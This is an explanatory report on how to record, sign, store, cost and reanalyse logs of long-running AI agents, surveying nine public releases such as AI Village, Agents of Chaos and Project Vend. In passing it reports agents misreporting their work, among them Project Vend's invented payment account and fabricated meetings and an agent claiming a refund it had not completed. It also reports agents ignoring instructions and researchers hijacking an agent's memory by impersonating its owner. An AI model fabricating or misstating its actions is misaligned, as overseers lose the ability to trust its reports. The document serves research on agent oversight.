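Suppose someone rewrites entry 2 on day 31. The hash for the night of day 12, recomputed from the rewritten log, no longer matches the token from that night. To hide the change, they would need a new token with an old date, which an honest authority won't issue. A change made at 20:00 on day 12, before the nightly hash, would go unnoticed. Hashing the log every hour would reduce the time for such a change to an hour.

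A timestamp shows only that the log existed in that form by a certain time. A dishonest team could keep two versions from the start, get tokens for both and publish the more flattering one. To prevent this, *Agent Record* (2026), another proposal submitted to the IETF, includes independent witnesses. They check that each new state of the log is consistent with the last one and publish their own signatures. For a small experiment, emailing the nightly hash to two researchers at other institutions would give much the same protection. The proposal also allows a hash of an agent's memory to be recorded, like the `memory_hash` in the refund step.

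A digital signature ties the log to whoever holds a secret key. The shop's relay program signs each nightly hash, and readers check the signature with a matching public key. The team should publish the public key before the run starts. The agent must not have access to the secret key, or it could sign a forgery. In Sharif's standard procedure, the agent signs its own records, although independent recorders should use a separate key. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), also submitted to the IETF, gives the key to the platform that operates the log and never to the agent.

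Birkholz and colleagues aim to ensure that a record matches what happened, but they acknowledge in their security notes that a signature can't guarantee this. It shows who produced the record and that nobody changed it after signing. They also allow signing only at the end of a conversation or at defined checkpoints. Checkpoints matter a great deal in a month-long run, because a signature can't reveal changes made before it.

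### Redacting without breaking the chain

The shop will have to remove customers' names before it publishes anything, and any removal changes the hashes. Sharif replaces each deleted record with a tombstone, a marker that keeps the record's number, time and original hash. The next entry still contains that hash, so a verifier can accept the gap. But a tombstone could hide an embarrassing step as easily as a customer's address, so a release should state how many tombstones it contains and the reason for each.

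Tombstones remove entire records, which is more than the shop needs if it only wants to hide a name. A finer method is to put a salted hash of each sensitive field into the entry from the beginning, and to keep the field and its salt elsewhere:

```
stored privately     customer: "Maria Lind"    salt: 8f2e61...
in the log           customer_hash: 41c7...
```

The chain covers only the second line, so the team can publish the log without the name and every hash still matches. If an auditor later needs to confirm who the customer was, the team can show the name and salt to only the auditor. This works only if the team sets it up before day 1, because adding it later would mean rebuilding the chain.

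### What a valid chain cannot show

The relay program did not handle J.'s release of the refund on day 15, because the click went from J.'s own browser to the payment company. Without J.'s intervention form, the log would omit the release and still pass every check, with unbroken hashes, 30 matching timestamps and valid signatures.

A hash chain also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written, such as a faulty tool's report of a payment that never happened. Sharif requires the agent to log an error after a crash so that the record has no gaps, but the hashes can't reveal that this entry was never written.

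Readers can find missing events only by comparing the log with outside records, such as the payment company's ledger. The model provider's bill is also useful, though teams tend to overlook it. If the provider charged for 6,040 calls and the log contains 6,000, the other 40 need explaining. They may be retries, or test prompts the team sent from a laptop. If a team publishes the totals from such records with its log, readers can check for gaps, which they can't do with the hashes alone.

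## Estimating what storage, cleaning and reading will cost

The saved requests take up more space than any other text in the pottery shop's run record, and almost all of their content is repeated. The scaffold resends the earlier conversation with every call, so if a team saves each request in full, an email that arrives at 9:00 is saved again with every call for the rest of the day.

Suppose the context starts each morning with 5,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and memory. Each call adds 500 tokens of replies and tool results, and the scaffold resets the conversation overnight. The first request of the day then has 5,000 tokens, the second 5,500 and the 200th 104,500. If a context starts with *b* tokens and grows by *a* tokens per call, *n* full requests contain

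nb + a·n(n − 1)/2

tokens. Storing each new piece only once takes b + na.

| What the team stores | One day | 30 days | Size at 4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request in full | 10.95 million tokens | 328.5 million tokens | 1.3 GB |
| Each new piece once | 105,000 tokens | 3.15 million tokens | 13 MB |

About 99% of the larger log is duplicate text. Doubling the number of calls between resets roughly quadruples the total size of the full requests but only doubles the amount of new text. If the scaffold reset the conversation every ten days instead of every night, the same 6,000 calls would fill about 12 GB.

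Providers' bills show the same repetition, because many providers charge less for text they have recently processed and still hold in a cache. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), an agent that matched classical texts with their translations sent 75 million tokens, 85% of which came from the cache.

### Storing each message once

*How Laminar compresses agent traces by 20x* (Robert, 2026) describes how one company's monitoring software removes duplicate messages. The software computes a hash of each message and stores the message under that hash the first time it appears. For each request, it saves only an ordered list of hashes. To rebuild the request for the refund step, a program reads the list, fetches the messages and joins them in order. The software keeps each message's original spacing and field order, so the rebuilt conversation matches the original byte for byte. A team should also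 save the settings, the headers and a hash of the complete request as sent, so that anyone can check the rebuilt request.

The lists of hashes can take up more space than the messages. If each call in the shop adds two messages, the month's lists contain 1.2 million hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 38 MB, three times as much as the messages. It takes less space to record request 2317 as request 2316 plus two new messages, and to write a full list only after a reset or an edit.

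Robert reports an average 20-fold saving for customers but elsewhere gives 5- to 10-fold for realistic long-running agents, so the saving depends on the run. The post also says that the unique text of a run can't exceed one context window, which is true only until the first compaction. The shop ends the month with 3.15 million tokens of text, although no request has more than 104,500.

Inspect now removes duplicate messages too. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, this and better compression shrink typical agent logs to about a tenth of their former size, and logs of longer runs shrink even more. But by default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. A team that wants them for all 6,000 calls has to change this setting before day 1.

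Anthropic is testing an option that avoids the repetition: Anthropic keeps the conversation, and the scaffold sends only new messages. But Anthropic deletes the conversation within an hour of its last use, so a team using this option has to save every piece of it and rebuild the context from its own copies.

### The storage bill

Once the duplicates are removed, the screenshots take up more space than the text. At an assumed 200 kB each, 6,000 screenshots come to 1.2 GB. In September 2026, Amazon charged $0.023 per gigabyte per month for standard cloud storage in its US East region. At that rate, storing the screenshots and the full requests costs about 6 cents a month, or $7 over ten years, and removing the duplicates saves 3 cents a month.

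Removing duplicates matters more when a model reads the log. *Insights Generator* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens. At that price, reading the shop's text once would cost $16 without the duplicates and $1,640 with them.

Logs of real coding agents suggest that the estimate for text is about right. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes 63.0 GB of log entries from 635,886 sessions, or 99 kB per session. That is 2.2 kB per tool call, close to the 2 kB that each call adds in the shop. The files use a format that normally compresses its contents, and Masters and colleagues found that the same format made data 3.0 to 4.5 times smaller. The raw text is therefore probably several times larger, but a month of the shop's logs would still fit in 100 MB. Other kinds of log can be much bigger. In Masters and colleagues' releases, a run of one customer-service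 benchmark takes 91 kB, and a run of a multi-agent system with detailed process records takes 4 MB.

### What people's time costs

Published figures mostly cover oversight and reading. The other rows in this budget for the shop are assumptions that use a rate of $50 an hour, and a team should replace them with its own figures.

| Task | Basis | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up and testing the recording | One working week | 40 | $2,000 |
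| Daily checks and intervention forms | One hour a day | 30 | $1,500 |
| Reviewing redactions | Six minutes for each of 400 people, plus a second check of one in ten | 44 | $2,200 |
| Documentation | Two working days | 16 | $800 |
| Answering access requests | Ten requests, two hours each | 20 | $1,000 |
| Reading | 1,400 steps at 1.5 minutes, plus 15 hours to write and test the questions | 50 | $2,500 |
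| Total | | 200 | $10,000 |

The week of setup should include a rehearsal in which someone rebuilds 20 random requests and checks their hashes, because if the team doesn't find a fault until day 15, half the record is already lost.

An hour a day may be too little time to budget for checking on an agent. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent designed and tested neural networks for about ten weeks, and someone spent one to two hours a day watching it during active phases. The team did not log token use systematically and could only estimate later that it was in the tens of millions, though saving the count with each call would have taken almost no effort.

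Redaction also takes less work when the log stores each message once. A customer's name in a morning email could be in nearly 200 full requests by the evening, but the team has to remove it from only one stored message. The team still has to check for the name in the agent's replies, the agent's memory and the screenshots.

Documentation is tempting to skip, but skipping it causes confusion later. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer the research questions of unpublished papers. Their paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model in all four main and pilot runs on OpenClaw. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyses a run from the same project but names the model as Opus 4.7. *Transect* may have used a different trial run, or one of the names may be a mistake. A short public list of every run,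 with its model and dates, would settle the question.

### Reading three million tokens

At 250 words a minute, one person would need nearly 160 hours, or about four working weeks, to read the shop's text. Larger collections would take too long for one person to read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 transcripts, many with more than 10,000 words. If each had 10,000 words, one person would need about two years of full-time work to read them all.

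AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team behind its six-day experiments spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs, and it lists nine people who worked on log analysis. At $50 an hour, a hundred hours would cost $5,000. The two main runs each had a $3,000 budget for model calls and used just over a third and about 40% of it, or roughly $2,200 together. The comparison is rough because the hundred hours may also cover the pilot runs and a later run that spent its whole budget in just over two days. Even so, a team that budgets only for the agent's model calls could leave out the larger expense.

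Models can do a first reading cheaply. *Insights Generator* compared five systems that look for patterns across sets of agent logs, and their average cost per analysis ranged from $5 to $44. *AgentHER* (2026) puts the cost of having models judge 3,000 short logs at about $3. But the August 2026 investigation that found falsified transcripts used roughly $400,000 in API credits.

The model's fee is a poor guide to the total cost, because people still have to decide what to look for and check the answers. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared manual and model-based analysis of 99 interview transcripts. The manual analysis took about 110 hours, including 92 to develop the categories. With a language model, one researcher needed about 40 hours, and the model's fees were 12.10 Canadian dollars, about 1% of the cost. *A Reliability Assessment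 of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate that three people would need a total of 35 hours to rate 100 five-minute calls, while models would cost a few dollars. It still keeps human review for two disputed criteria and for a tenth of the rest.

Transect, software that Pilditch and colleagues built, shows how a team could choose which steps to read. In their example, the agents generated about 13 million tokens, mostly in sub-agents. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each of the main agent's 580 outputs with an activity, such as debugging or writing up. It labeled each output five times, with up to three outputs on either side as context. All five labels agreed for 82% of the outputs.

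The same method would work for the shop, with questions such as whether the agent promised a refund. It would cost more than a single pass because the model would read each step up to 35 times. That comes to about 105 million tokens, or $525 at the Opus 4.6 price, not counting instructions or replies. If the labels disagreed as often as in the example, a person would need to review about 1,100 steps.

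A model can also give the same wrong answer five times. Pilditch and colleagues do not claim that their software saves time, and they acknowledge that agreement doesn't show a label is correct. The budget therefore includes another 300 steps picked at random from those where the labels agreed. The team should also save the model's prompts and answers, since a later run of the same analysis may produce different labels.

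Kapoor and colleagues recommend treating log analysis as a main result of an experiment. In practice this means setting aside the 50 hours for the analysis before the run starts, while there is still money to assign.

### Comparing the cost with another run

Running the shop for another month could cost less than $10,000. Model input would cost at most $1,640 at the Opus 4.6 price, and probably much less with caching. In *When Do Agents Help?*, caching cut the bill from about $8.30 to $2.03. Daily checks would add $1,500. The rest would be stock, postage and any losses. Losses can be large for a real business such as the Stockholm café.

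But a rerun would leave the first month as hard to check as before, so the comparison is more useful for benchmarks, where a team can reset the environment. If a test takes a minute and costs a few cents, it may be reasonable to keep the configuration, the results and a sample of logs, and to pay for a rerun if someone asks. This works only if the model is still available. Discarding the other logs may not save money either, because old logs can be reused. *AgentHER* trained a model on 3,000 of them for $7.18 in total, less than the cost of 200 new runs of the benchmark.

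Only $3,500 of the shop's budget has to be spent by day 30, on setup and daily checks. Reading, redaction and documentation can wait, although documentation gets harder as people forget. A team short of money should record everything except personal data it has no right to keep, and publish later.

### What to drop first

Some cuts lose little or no evidence, and a team should make them in roughly this order:

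1. Replace duplicate messages and identical screenshots with references. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) went further and discarded examples in which an action left the screen unchanged. This makes sense for training data, but in a run record an unchanged screen may be the only sign that a click failed.
2. Delete anything that a program can make again from the master copy, such as the ATIF version or a search index.
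3. Delete large public files that the agent downloaded, such as software packages, if a lasting archive holds the same version. Keep the name, version and hash.
4. Delete screen video that the model never received.
5. Shrink stored screenshots to the size that the model received, but no smaller.

Video is the first item with a noticeable storage cost. Recording the shop's screen around the clock at one megabit per second would produce 324 GB, which costs about $90 a year to store. The 13 MB of text costs less than a tenth of a cent per month, so saving space is a poor reason to delete it.

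Keeping only some of the data is defensible when the volume is very large, when a rerun could replace what is lost, or when the law or a promise to a customer requires deletion. The team should set the rule for what to keep before day 1, so that it doesn't depend on how the run turns out. Keeping the video from every tenth day is fair, but keeping it only from days with good sales would mislead readers.

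It should also publish a drops manifest, a list of what an analysis or release leaves out and why. Masters and colleagues propose that the manifest also state what remains: a full log, a redacted one, one with restricted access, a derived summary or only a description. The entry for the shop's video could read:

```
left out       screen video, days 1 to 30 (324 GB)
kept instead   all screenshots that the model received
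reason         storage cost
rule set       before day 1
recoverable    no: deleted on day 60
what remains   full log of all 6,000 steps, without video
```

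## What existing public releases contain

Teams rarely publish a list of what they left out of a public release of agent logs. Readers usually have to work it out from the dataset's description, a paper's footnotes and the files themselves.

The table below covers nine projects, four of which are field experiments. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* covers an experiment in which agents share a group chat. In *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents. Kirgis and colleagues had agents spend six days on the research questions of unpublished papers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first month or so of an office shop that a Claude model ran.

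Three projects collected logs of coding agents in everyday use. AgentLogs (Richards and colleagues) contains logs gathered from GitHub. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains sessions from programmers who chose to share them. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains logs of agents that start on a schedule or when something happens in a project.

The other two come from closed tests and are included for contrast. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested coding agents on an app built with the web framework Ruby on Rails, and *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) had models play an elimination game against each other.

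"Not described" means that the published description doesn't mention the item, although the files may still contain it.

| Release | Model | What the model received | Results of its actions | Memory over time | Human acts | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Named for each agent | Exact requests withheld | Tool output and screenshots | About 165,000 entries | Messages in the group chat | Dated changelog, no code |
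| Agents of Chaos | Named for each agent | Not described | Session logs | Edits for three of six agents | Discord messages | OpenClaw, which is open source |
| Research-paper study | Named for each run | Not described | Detailed logs for one of two questions | Not described | Three, described in the paper | OpenClaw, with changes described in the paper |
| Project Vend | Named | Part of the system prompt | Selected episodes | A few notes, retold | Selected episodes | List of tools |
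| AgentLogs | Missing for 25.3% of sessions | Prompts, often without their context | Yes | Not described | What started each session | Not described |
| SWE-chat | Probably, since the cost figures need it | Prompts, without attached images | Yes | Not described | Prompts and interruptions | Name of the coding agent |
| GH-AWTrace | Not described | Full prompts missing in the cases shown | Partly | Not described | What triggered each run | Workflow file, perhaps in another version |
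| Agents on Rails | Named | Full transcript | Command output and test verdicts | Not described | Not described | Not yet public |
| Agent Island | Named for each player | Not described | Messages, votes and winner | Not described | No people take part | Not yet public |

### AI Village

AI Village has the most detailed release of the four field experiments. Its agents have worked since April 2025 and now run for four hours every weekday, and the project costs about $10,000 a month, according to Binksmith. The release contains about 1.14 million turns in which an agent used its computer, plus 123,000 rows of chat. Each computer turn includes the agent's action, the model's raw messages, the tool's output and a pointer to a screenshot. Anyone can read the description, but AI Digest reviews each request for the files by hand. Applicants agree not to re-identify anyone and not to train AI systems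 on the data without permission.

AI Digest leaves out the raw model calls, which contain the exact prompts, and says it may share them separately with researchers it has vetted. Binksmith explains that each prompt combines basic instructions from the team, the agent's own memory and recent events in the Village. A reader can rebuild part of a prompt from the memory and events, which are in the release. But the scaffold's code and full instructions are not public, so nobody outside the team can confirm that a rebuilt prompt matches what the model received.

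The changelog partly makes up for this by dating changes to prompts, tools, memory and models. AI Digest asks researchers to read it before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time.

From April to August 2025, any viewer could also influence the agents by writing in the group chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. The release gives the speaker of each message, so a researcher can often tell whether an idea came from a viewer. After the team closed the chat to viewers, people could still email the agents. The list of files has no export of the agents' mailboxes, so the data may not include emails that no agent opened.

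Binksmith writes that the team intervenes very rarely, typically with a message to start each goal and one to four more during the week. These messages appear in the chat. But an agent also needs the team's approval before it contacts a real person who has not written first, and each decision changes what the agent does next. No separate file lists these decisions, so a researcher would have to search the event timeline or the tool output to count them. The total number of interventions could be much higher than the number of chat messages suggests.

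The most convenient files are the least reliable. For simple analyses, AI Digest recommends a single transcript of the chat and supplies a short example script that counts uses of "genuinely". Claude agents have written the word 2.3 times as often as all the other agents combined, but this is a raw count, so they may simply have written more. The transcript works well for studying wording, but its evidence of what happened is mostly the agents' own accounts, and AI Digest warns that agents misreport. To check whether an agent sent an invitation, a researcher has to find the relevant turn and look at the screenshot. The release also has about 800 summaries written by a language model without access to the contents of the computer sessions, and AI Digest acknowledges that the summaries contain errors.

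AI Digest publishes a list of what it removed, which is close to a drops manifest. It replaced passwords and keys with a visible marker. It also hid a small number of screenshots that seemed to contain personal information and marked each with a flag, but many of these turned out to contain none.

The dataset grows roughly every week, so two papers can use the same dataset name but analyse different data, and readers can't tell unless the papers state when they downloaded it. AI Digest counts days from 2 April 2025 and skips most weekends, while Binksmith gives 1 April as the start, so the timestamps in the files are a safer source for dates.

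### Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues link case studies to their raw logs. For the case in which an agent reset its email client to protect a secret, readers can open the Discord channel from 2 to 7 February and the agent's session from 7 February. The paper reports that the agent asked for confirmation and that the researcher approved the reset again, and readers can check this against both sides of the exchange.

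Agents of Chaos' companion page, *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), traces how the agents' text files changed over 22 days. It covers 707 edits across 335 sessions, and readers can click on an edit to open its session. Only 77 of the edits belong to sessions in the case studies, so the page also covers a lot of ordinary activity that no one picked for being dramatic. The introduction has "707 files", but the counter below it shows that these are edits, and one file can have many.

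The page covers only Ash, Doug and Mira, three of the six agents. Ash and the three missing agents ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Any comparison of how the two models managed their memory would therefore include only one Kimi agent.

The record of the attack in which an outsider copied the owner's display name also has a gap. The page has three full versions of Ash's memory file, one from 4 February and two saved ten minutes apart on 11 February, the day of the attack. In the last one, the agent is still called Amber and the attacker still controls the contents. Ash got its name back in a separate recovery session, but Agents of Chaos has no record of anyone overwriting the memory file in that session. The agent may have changed a different file, or someone may have repaired the memory in a way the software behind the page doesn't count as an edit. A reader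 would have to search the recovery session's log to find out.

The logs are useful for checking the team's more striking claims. Ash wrote a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, and Doug and Mira wrote a long essay on the cognition of autonomous agents. According to the companion page, the agents decided to write these texts without being prompted by a researcher. This may be true, but Shapira and colleagues report that the agents rarely acted alone when they had the chance. A reader can open the session and look for the message just before the essay, but this may not settle the question, because the suggestion could have come days earlier, as it did with the pottery shop's discount campaign.

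The participants were AI researchers rather than ordinary users, and they knew they were dealing with agents and were trying to make them fail. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do, so these logs are not suitable for calculating a failure rate.

### The research-paper study

The study by Kirgis and colleagues comes from CRUX, the project behind the App Store experiment. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, at least one author of each unpublished paper graded the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. One question was about measuring and controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable.

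The agents handled the engineering well: they searched the literature, repaired rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. Many of the reasons Kirgis and colleagues give for the failure come from the logs. For example, the agent on the personas question budgeted 42 hours for open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. With the log, a reader can check the timing and judge whether the decision was as hasty as it sounds.

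According to the abstract, the team is releasing the expert reviews, survey responses, code repositories and logs. According to a footnote in the version of 10 August 2026, however, the team did not disclose the detailed logs or the agent's paper for the question on tables, because that question came from the one of the two original papers that was still unpublished. The team later repeated the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to see whether the scaffold was to blame, and presumably withheld those logs too. If so, readers can examine the logs of only one of the three runs behind the main findings.

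This affects at least one of the study's arguments. A fault in OpenClaw kept crashing sessions, so the team added a patch that reset the session and pointed the agent back to its project files. Kirgis and colleagues count the patch as one human intervention, but it triggered 14 resets in the run on tables and five in the run on personas, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The study found that agents increasingly ignored their instructions as the runs went on, and lost context could be part of the cause. The team doubts that the resets mattered much, because the two runs had very different numbers of resets but similar failures and papers of similar quality. Two runs on different questions are weak evidence for this, and the run with more resets did score a point lower. Readers don't have access to the log that would best help them judge the effect of the resets.

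The other two interventions were a 24-hour extension and a request to rewrite the papers more clearly. Kirgis and colleagues also mention that people provided credentials and set up the repository, but they don't count this setup among the three interventions, perhaps because it happened before the run started. A dated list would show whether it did. The paper is also unclear about how many times a sub-agent reviewed the agents' drafts without ever accepting one. It reports dozens of rounds in the introduction and fifteen in the results section.

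The survey is an unusual and valuable part of the release. Twelve collaborators wrote down their predictions before anyone shared results. Nine of the 11 who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, which did not happen. Kirgis and colleagues admit they may have noticed failures more readily when the failures fitted their expectations. Because the predictions are public, readers can compare them with what the team found.

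It is less clear whether outsiders can get the complete scaffold. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology's essay about the study had not found all the prompts and the software that coordinated them on GitHub, and asked for them. One comment doesn't prove that they are missing. The scaffold matters in this study because it contained the instructions for how long the agents should explore and when they should ask for reviews.

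### Project Vend

For its first shop, Anthropic published an excerpt from the system prompt, a list of the agent's tools, a chart of the shop's net value and a selection of episodes. It reported that the agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

The article doesn't mention a release of logs, and a web search in December 2026 found no public dataset of them. The search did not cover Andon Labs' later projects, such as the San Francisco store and the Stockholm café, so public logs from those may exist.

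The log would be most interesting for 31 March and 1 April 2025. The agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic writes that it does not understand what triggered the episode. Outsiders would need the agent's exact contexts and notes from those two days to test any explanation.

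Readers can't check the chart either, because the shop's net value depends on how the team priced unsold stock, including metal cubes that the agent had bought for more than it charged. Readers would also need the complete record to check a statement such as "the agent raised a price because of high demand only once", since selected episodes might leave out other increases.

This sample lacks ordinary customers. Nearly everyone who bought from the shop worked at Anthropic, and many of them immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It also largely lacks real wholesalers, because the agent's email tool could not send real emails and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in several offices of AI companies and similar firms, so their customers were probably just as unusual.

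Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) describes a new version of the shop with a second agent as its chief executive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for special deals eight times as often as it refused them. This could mean that the chief executive was lenient or that the shopkeeper had learned to ask only for sensible deals, and a reader would need to see the requests to tell which.

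### Coding agents in everyday use

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which are folders with a full history of changes. When a coding agent finishes a task there, it usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that people can review and accept. GitHub keeps its own record of what happens to the work, which gives logs of coding agents an advantage over those of most field experiments.

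AgentLogs contains 635,886 sessions from 40,565 public repositories. Richards and colleagues didn't need permission to collect them, since GitHub shows the logs of its cloud agents to anyone who visits a public repository. As a result, AgentLogs includes sessions that ended in an error and pull requests that nobody accepted. It leaves out private repositories, agents that run on a developer's own computer, and projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars. About 99% of the linked runs come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot, so the data is poorly suited to comparing agents.

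In SWE-chat, developers opted in by installing a logging tool called Entire. Baumann and colleagues have almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. The tool publishes a session only when the developer commits code, which means saving it to the project's history. If a developer gives up and throws the agent's work away, the log never reaches the dataset. Baumann and colleagues estimate how much this could matter. A language model gave the sessions an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If a share *a* of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a rating of zero, the true average would be

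(1 − a) × 73.2

This gives 65.9 if 10% of sessions are missing and 51.2 if 30% are, but nobody knows the real share. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, whose developers presumably know the tool better than most.

The largest gap in GH-AWTrace exists because GitHub deletes the logs of public runs after at most 90 days. Khelifi and colleagues found records of 4.1 million runs by 25,014 workflows, which are files that tell an agent what to do and when to start, but they could save logs only from 23 June to 21 September 2026. Earlier logs, including those from spring 2026, had already been deleted. Many of the archives they downloaded were empty. An early sample suggests that most were empty because GitHub had skipped the job. The 562,877 archives that weren't empty came from only 6,040 of the workflows.

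In all three datasets, it can be hard to determine what the agent was told. AgentLogs includes the developers' prompts, unlike TraceLab, another collection of coding sessions, from which they were removed. But the record of a session often lacks the project's instruction file or the discussion that the prompt refers to. A prompt such as "fix this" is hard to interpret without the comment above it. The missing text often appears somewhere in the log, though Richards and colleagues warn that it may be hard to extract reliably. The model's name is missing for about 161,000 sessions.

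In the examples Khelifi and colleagues show from GH-AWTrace, the log can include the location and size of the prompt file but not its full text. The dataset links each run to a workflow file, but the developers may have edited that file after the run. The run record includes the identifier of the version used, so a reader could look up the right file as long as the repository exists.

SWE-chat comes closest to a full record of the conversation. It includes tool results and, for more than 6,600 sessions, the model's reasoning, but it omits images attached to prompts. In one example, the agent reports that it has fixed a feature and the user replies with a screenshot of the feature still broken, but the dataset includes only the text of the reply.

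GitHub marked 31.7% of the nonempty archives in GH-AWTrace as belonging to failed runs, but this is not the agents' failure rate. In one case, the model provider rejected the scaffold's login after the agent had done part of the work, and a retry also failed. In another, an access rule stopped the agent from reading the report it was supposed to sort, and the agent reported this. AgentLogs includes the linked pull requests but not the commits. It also doesn't match events on a pull request to sessions, so if an agent worked on the same change three times, a reader may struggle to tell which attempt convinced the reviewer.

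Counts over time can also mislead. AgentLogs has a spike of 54,299 sessions between 24 November and 8 December 2025, and 35,080 of them began with a request for a code review, which is rare at other times. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded reviews as agent sessions, so the spike may not reflect a real increase in use.

Figures also change between snapshots. Version 0.2 of AgentLogs had 549,239 sessions. The sample code on Richards and colleagues' page for that version downloads version 0.2, which lacks the later tables of pull requests and runs. The latest paper states that AgentLogs covers 50.4 times as many repositories as SWE-chat. The current totals give a ratio of 57, so the 50.4 figure probably comes from an older snapshot.

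The share of agent-written code in SWE-chat that ended up in a commit rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 snapshot to 59.4% in the September one. Over the same period, the number of repositories more than tripled and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, so the later figure describes a different group of developers and tools. Agents may also have improved, but a comparison limited to repositories in both versions would be more convincing evidence of that.

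### Two sets of test runs

Kryukov and Petrov published 792 run directories. Each contains the full transcript, the agent's code change, the result of every hidden test, the number of steps and tokens, and the cost in dollars. Because the tests ran separately from the agent, readers can see whether a confident final message was justified, which is rarely as clear in field experiments.

Twelve models attempted 21 tasks three times each, which makes 756 scored runs, but the announcement does not explain the other 36 runs. They may be aborted attempts or runs of a model that the team dropped, and one line in a manifest would have explained them. All models ran at their provider's default effort level, which the provider can change. The scaffold was not yet public in August 2026.

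The transcripts also contained the team's key for paid model calls, because one model, Muse Spark 1.2, began many of its runs by listing the settings of the computer it was on. Kryukov and Petrov searched every file and removed the key before publication. They advise others to assume that any secret an agent can access will end up in a log.

Murphy released the logs of 999 games, each with seven players drawn from a pool of 49 models. The players talk in private, make speeches and vote each other out, and the logs include the private messages and the reasons for each vote. Murphy also published a list of the exact games analyzed, along with code that downloads them and recalculates the ranking. This avoids confusion over snapshots. The maintainers of AI Village could do the same for each paper that uses their data.

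The list contains only completed games with a clear winner. If a model often caused games to crash, those failures would be missing from it. The logs include the models' reasoning only where the provider reveals it, so a study of how players plan their betrayals would have to exclude some companies' models. Outsiders can recalculate the ranking but can't yet play new games under the same conditions, because Murphy planned to release the software for running them after peer review.

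### What is missing most often

None of the nine releases is described as including the exact request for every model call. At least two of the projects did record their calls. AI Digest has them but withholds them, and Kirgis and colleagues read the raw calls themselves but list only "run logs" among the released materials. Teams that have saved the requests could still publish them or offer them to approved researchers.

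Independent records of what happened are rare in the field experiments. The coding datasets have GitHub's pull requests and run results, and the Rails project has its tests, but nobody mentions publishing a bank statement, mailbox export or supplier's invoice from a field experiment. AI Village's screenshots are the best substitute, but they show only what was on the agent's screen.

Most releases name a single model for each agent, run or session, without showing whether another model answered some of the calls. Human actions are easy to find only when they were chat messages. Only Kirgis and colleagues describe a complete list of interventions, and even there it is somewhat unclear what counted as an intervention. Only AI Village and *Agents of Chaos* provide a history of the agents' memory.

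If the pottery shop had published its month of logs in the same form as AI Village, the tool output would show that the payment company held the $38 refund, so readers could tell that the agent's statement "I've refunded the $38" was premature. But the release would list Claude Fable 5 as the shop's model, and readers could not tell that Opus 4.8 had handled the refund. The release would also omit J.'s click on the payment company's website.

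## What outsiders have found by reanalysing released logs

Even an incomplete log can be useful to outsiders. The broadest test of this so far is *Rollout Cards* (Masters and colleagues, May 2026), which audited the software that produces agents' scores, recalculated published results and searched four older releases for new findings.

### Failed runs missing from the score

Masters and colleagues audited the code of 50 popular repositories that test or train agents to see what the software does when a run crashes, times out or ends in an answer that the grader can't read. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the score. Eleven included failures in the score, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and nine logged them where a reader of the score wouldn't see them. These add up to 51 because one repository appears in two groups.

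The software for SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, can overstate a model's accuracy. It labels an unreadable response "not attempted" and leaves questions with that label out of the reported accuracy. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 unreadable ones would score 75%.

The audit covers only code, so a paper that used one of these repositories may still have reported the number of failures in its text. The repositories were also chosen deliberately, so the result is not an estimate for all agent research. But if none of 50 widely used tools shows the number of failures, most researchers will probably see it only if they look for it.

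The paper also lists 37 cases in which two tools or reports give different values for what looks like the same measurement. For one request, two conventions gave 260,421 and 130,213 input tokens because they count text from the provider's cache differently. Most of the 37 comparisons are looser than this. The paper labels only five as comparing the same output under two rules, and one of those five actually compares two different agents.

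### The SWE-bench gap, worked by hand

Masters and colleagues compared two public entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Both entries used the same version of GPT-4o but different scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless. SWE-agent submitted no fix for 50 of the problems, and Agentless submitted none for 4. They found that Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing submissions count as failures and by 13.3 if they are excluded.

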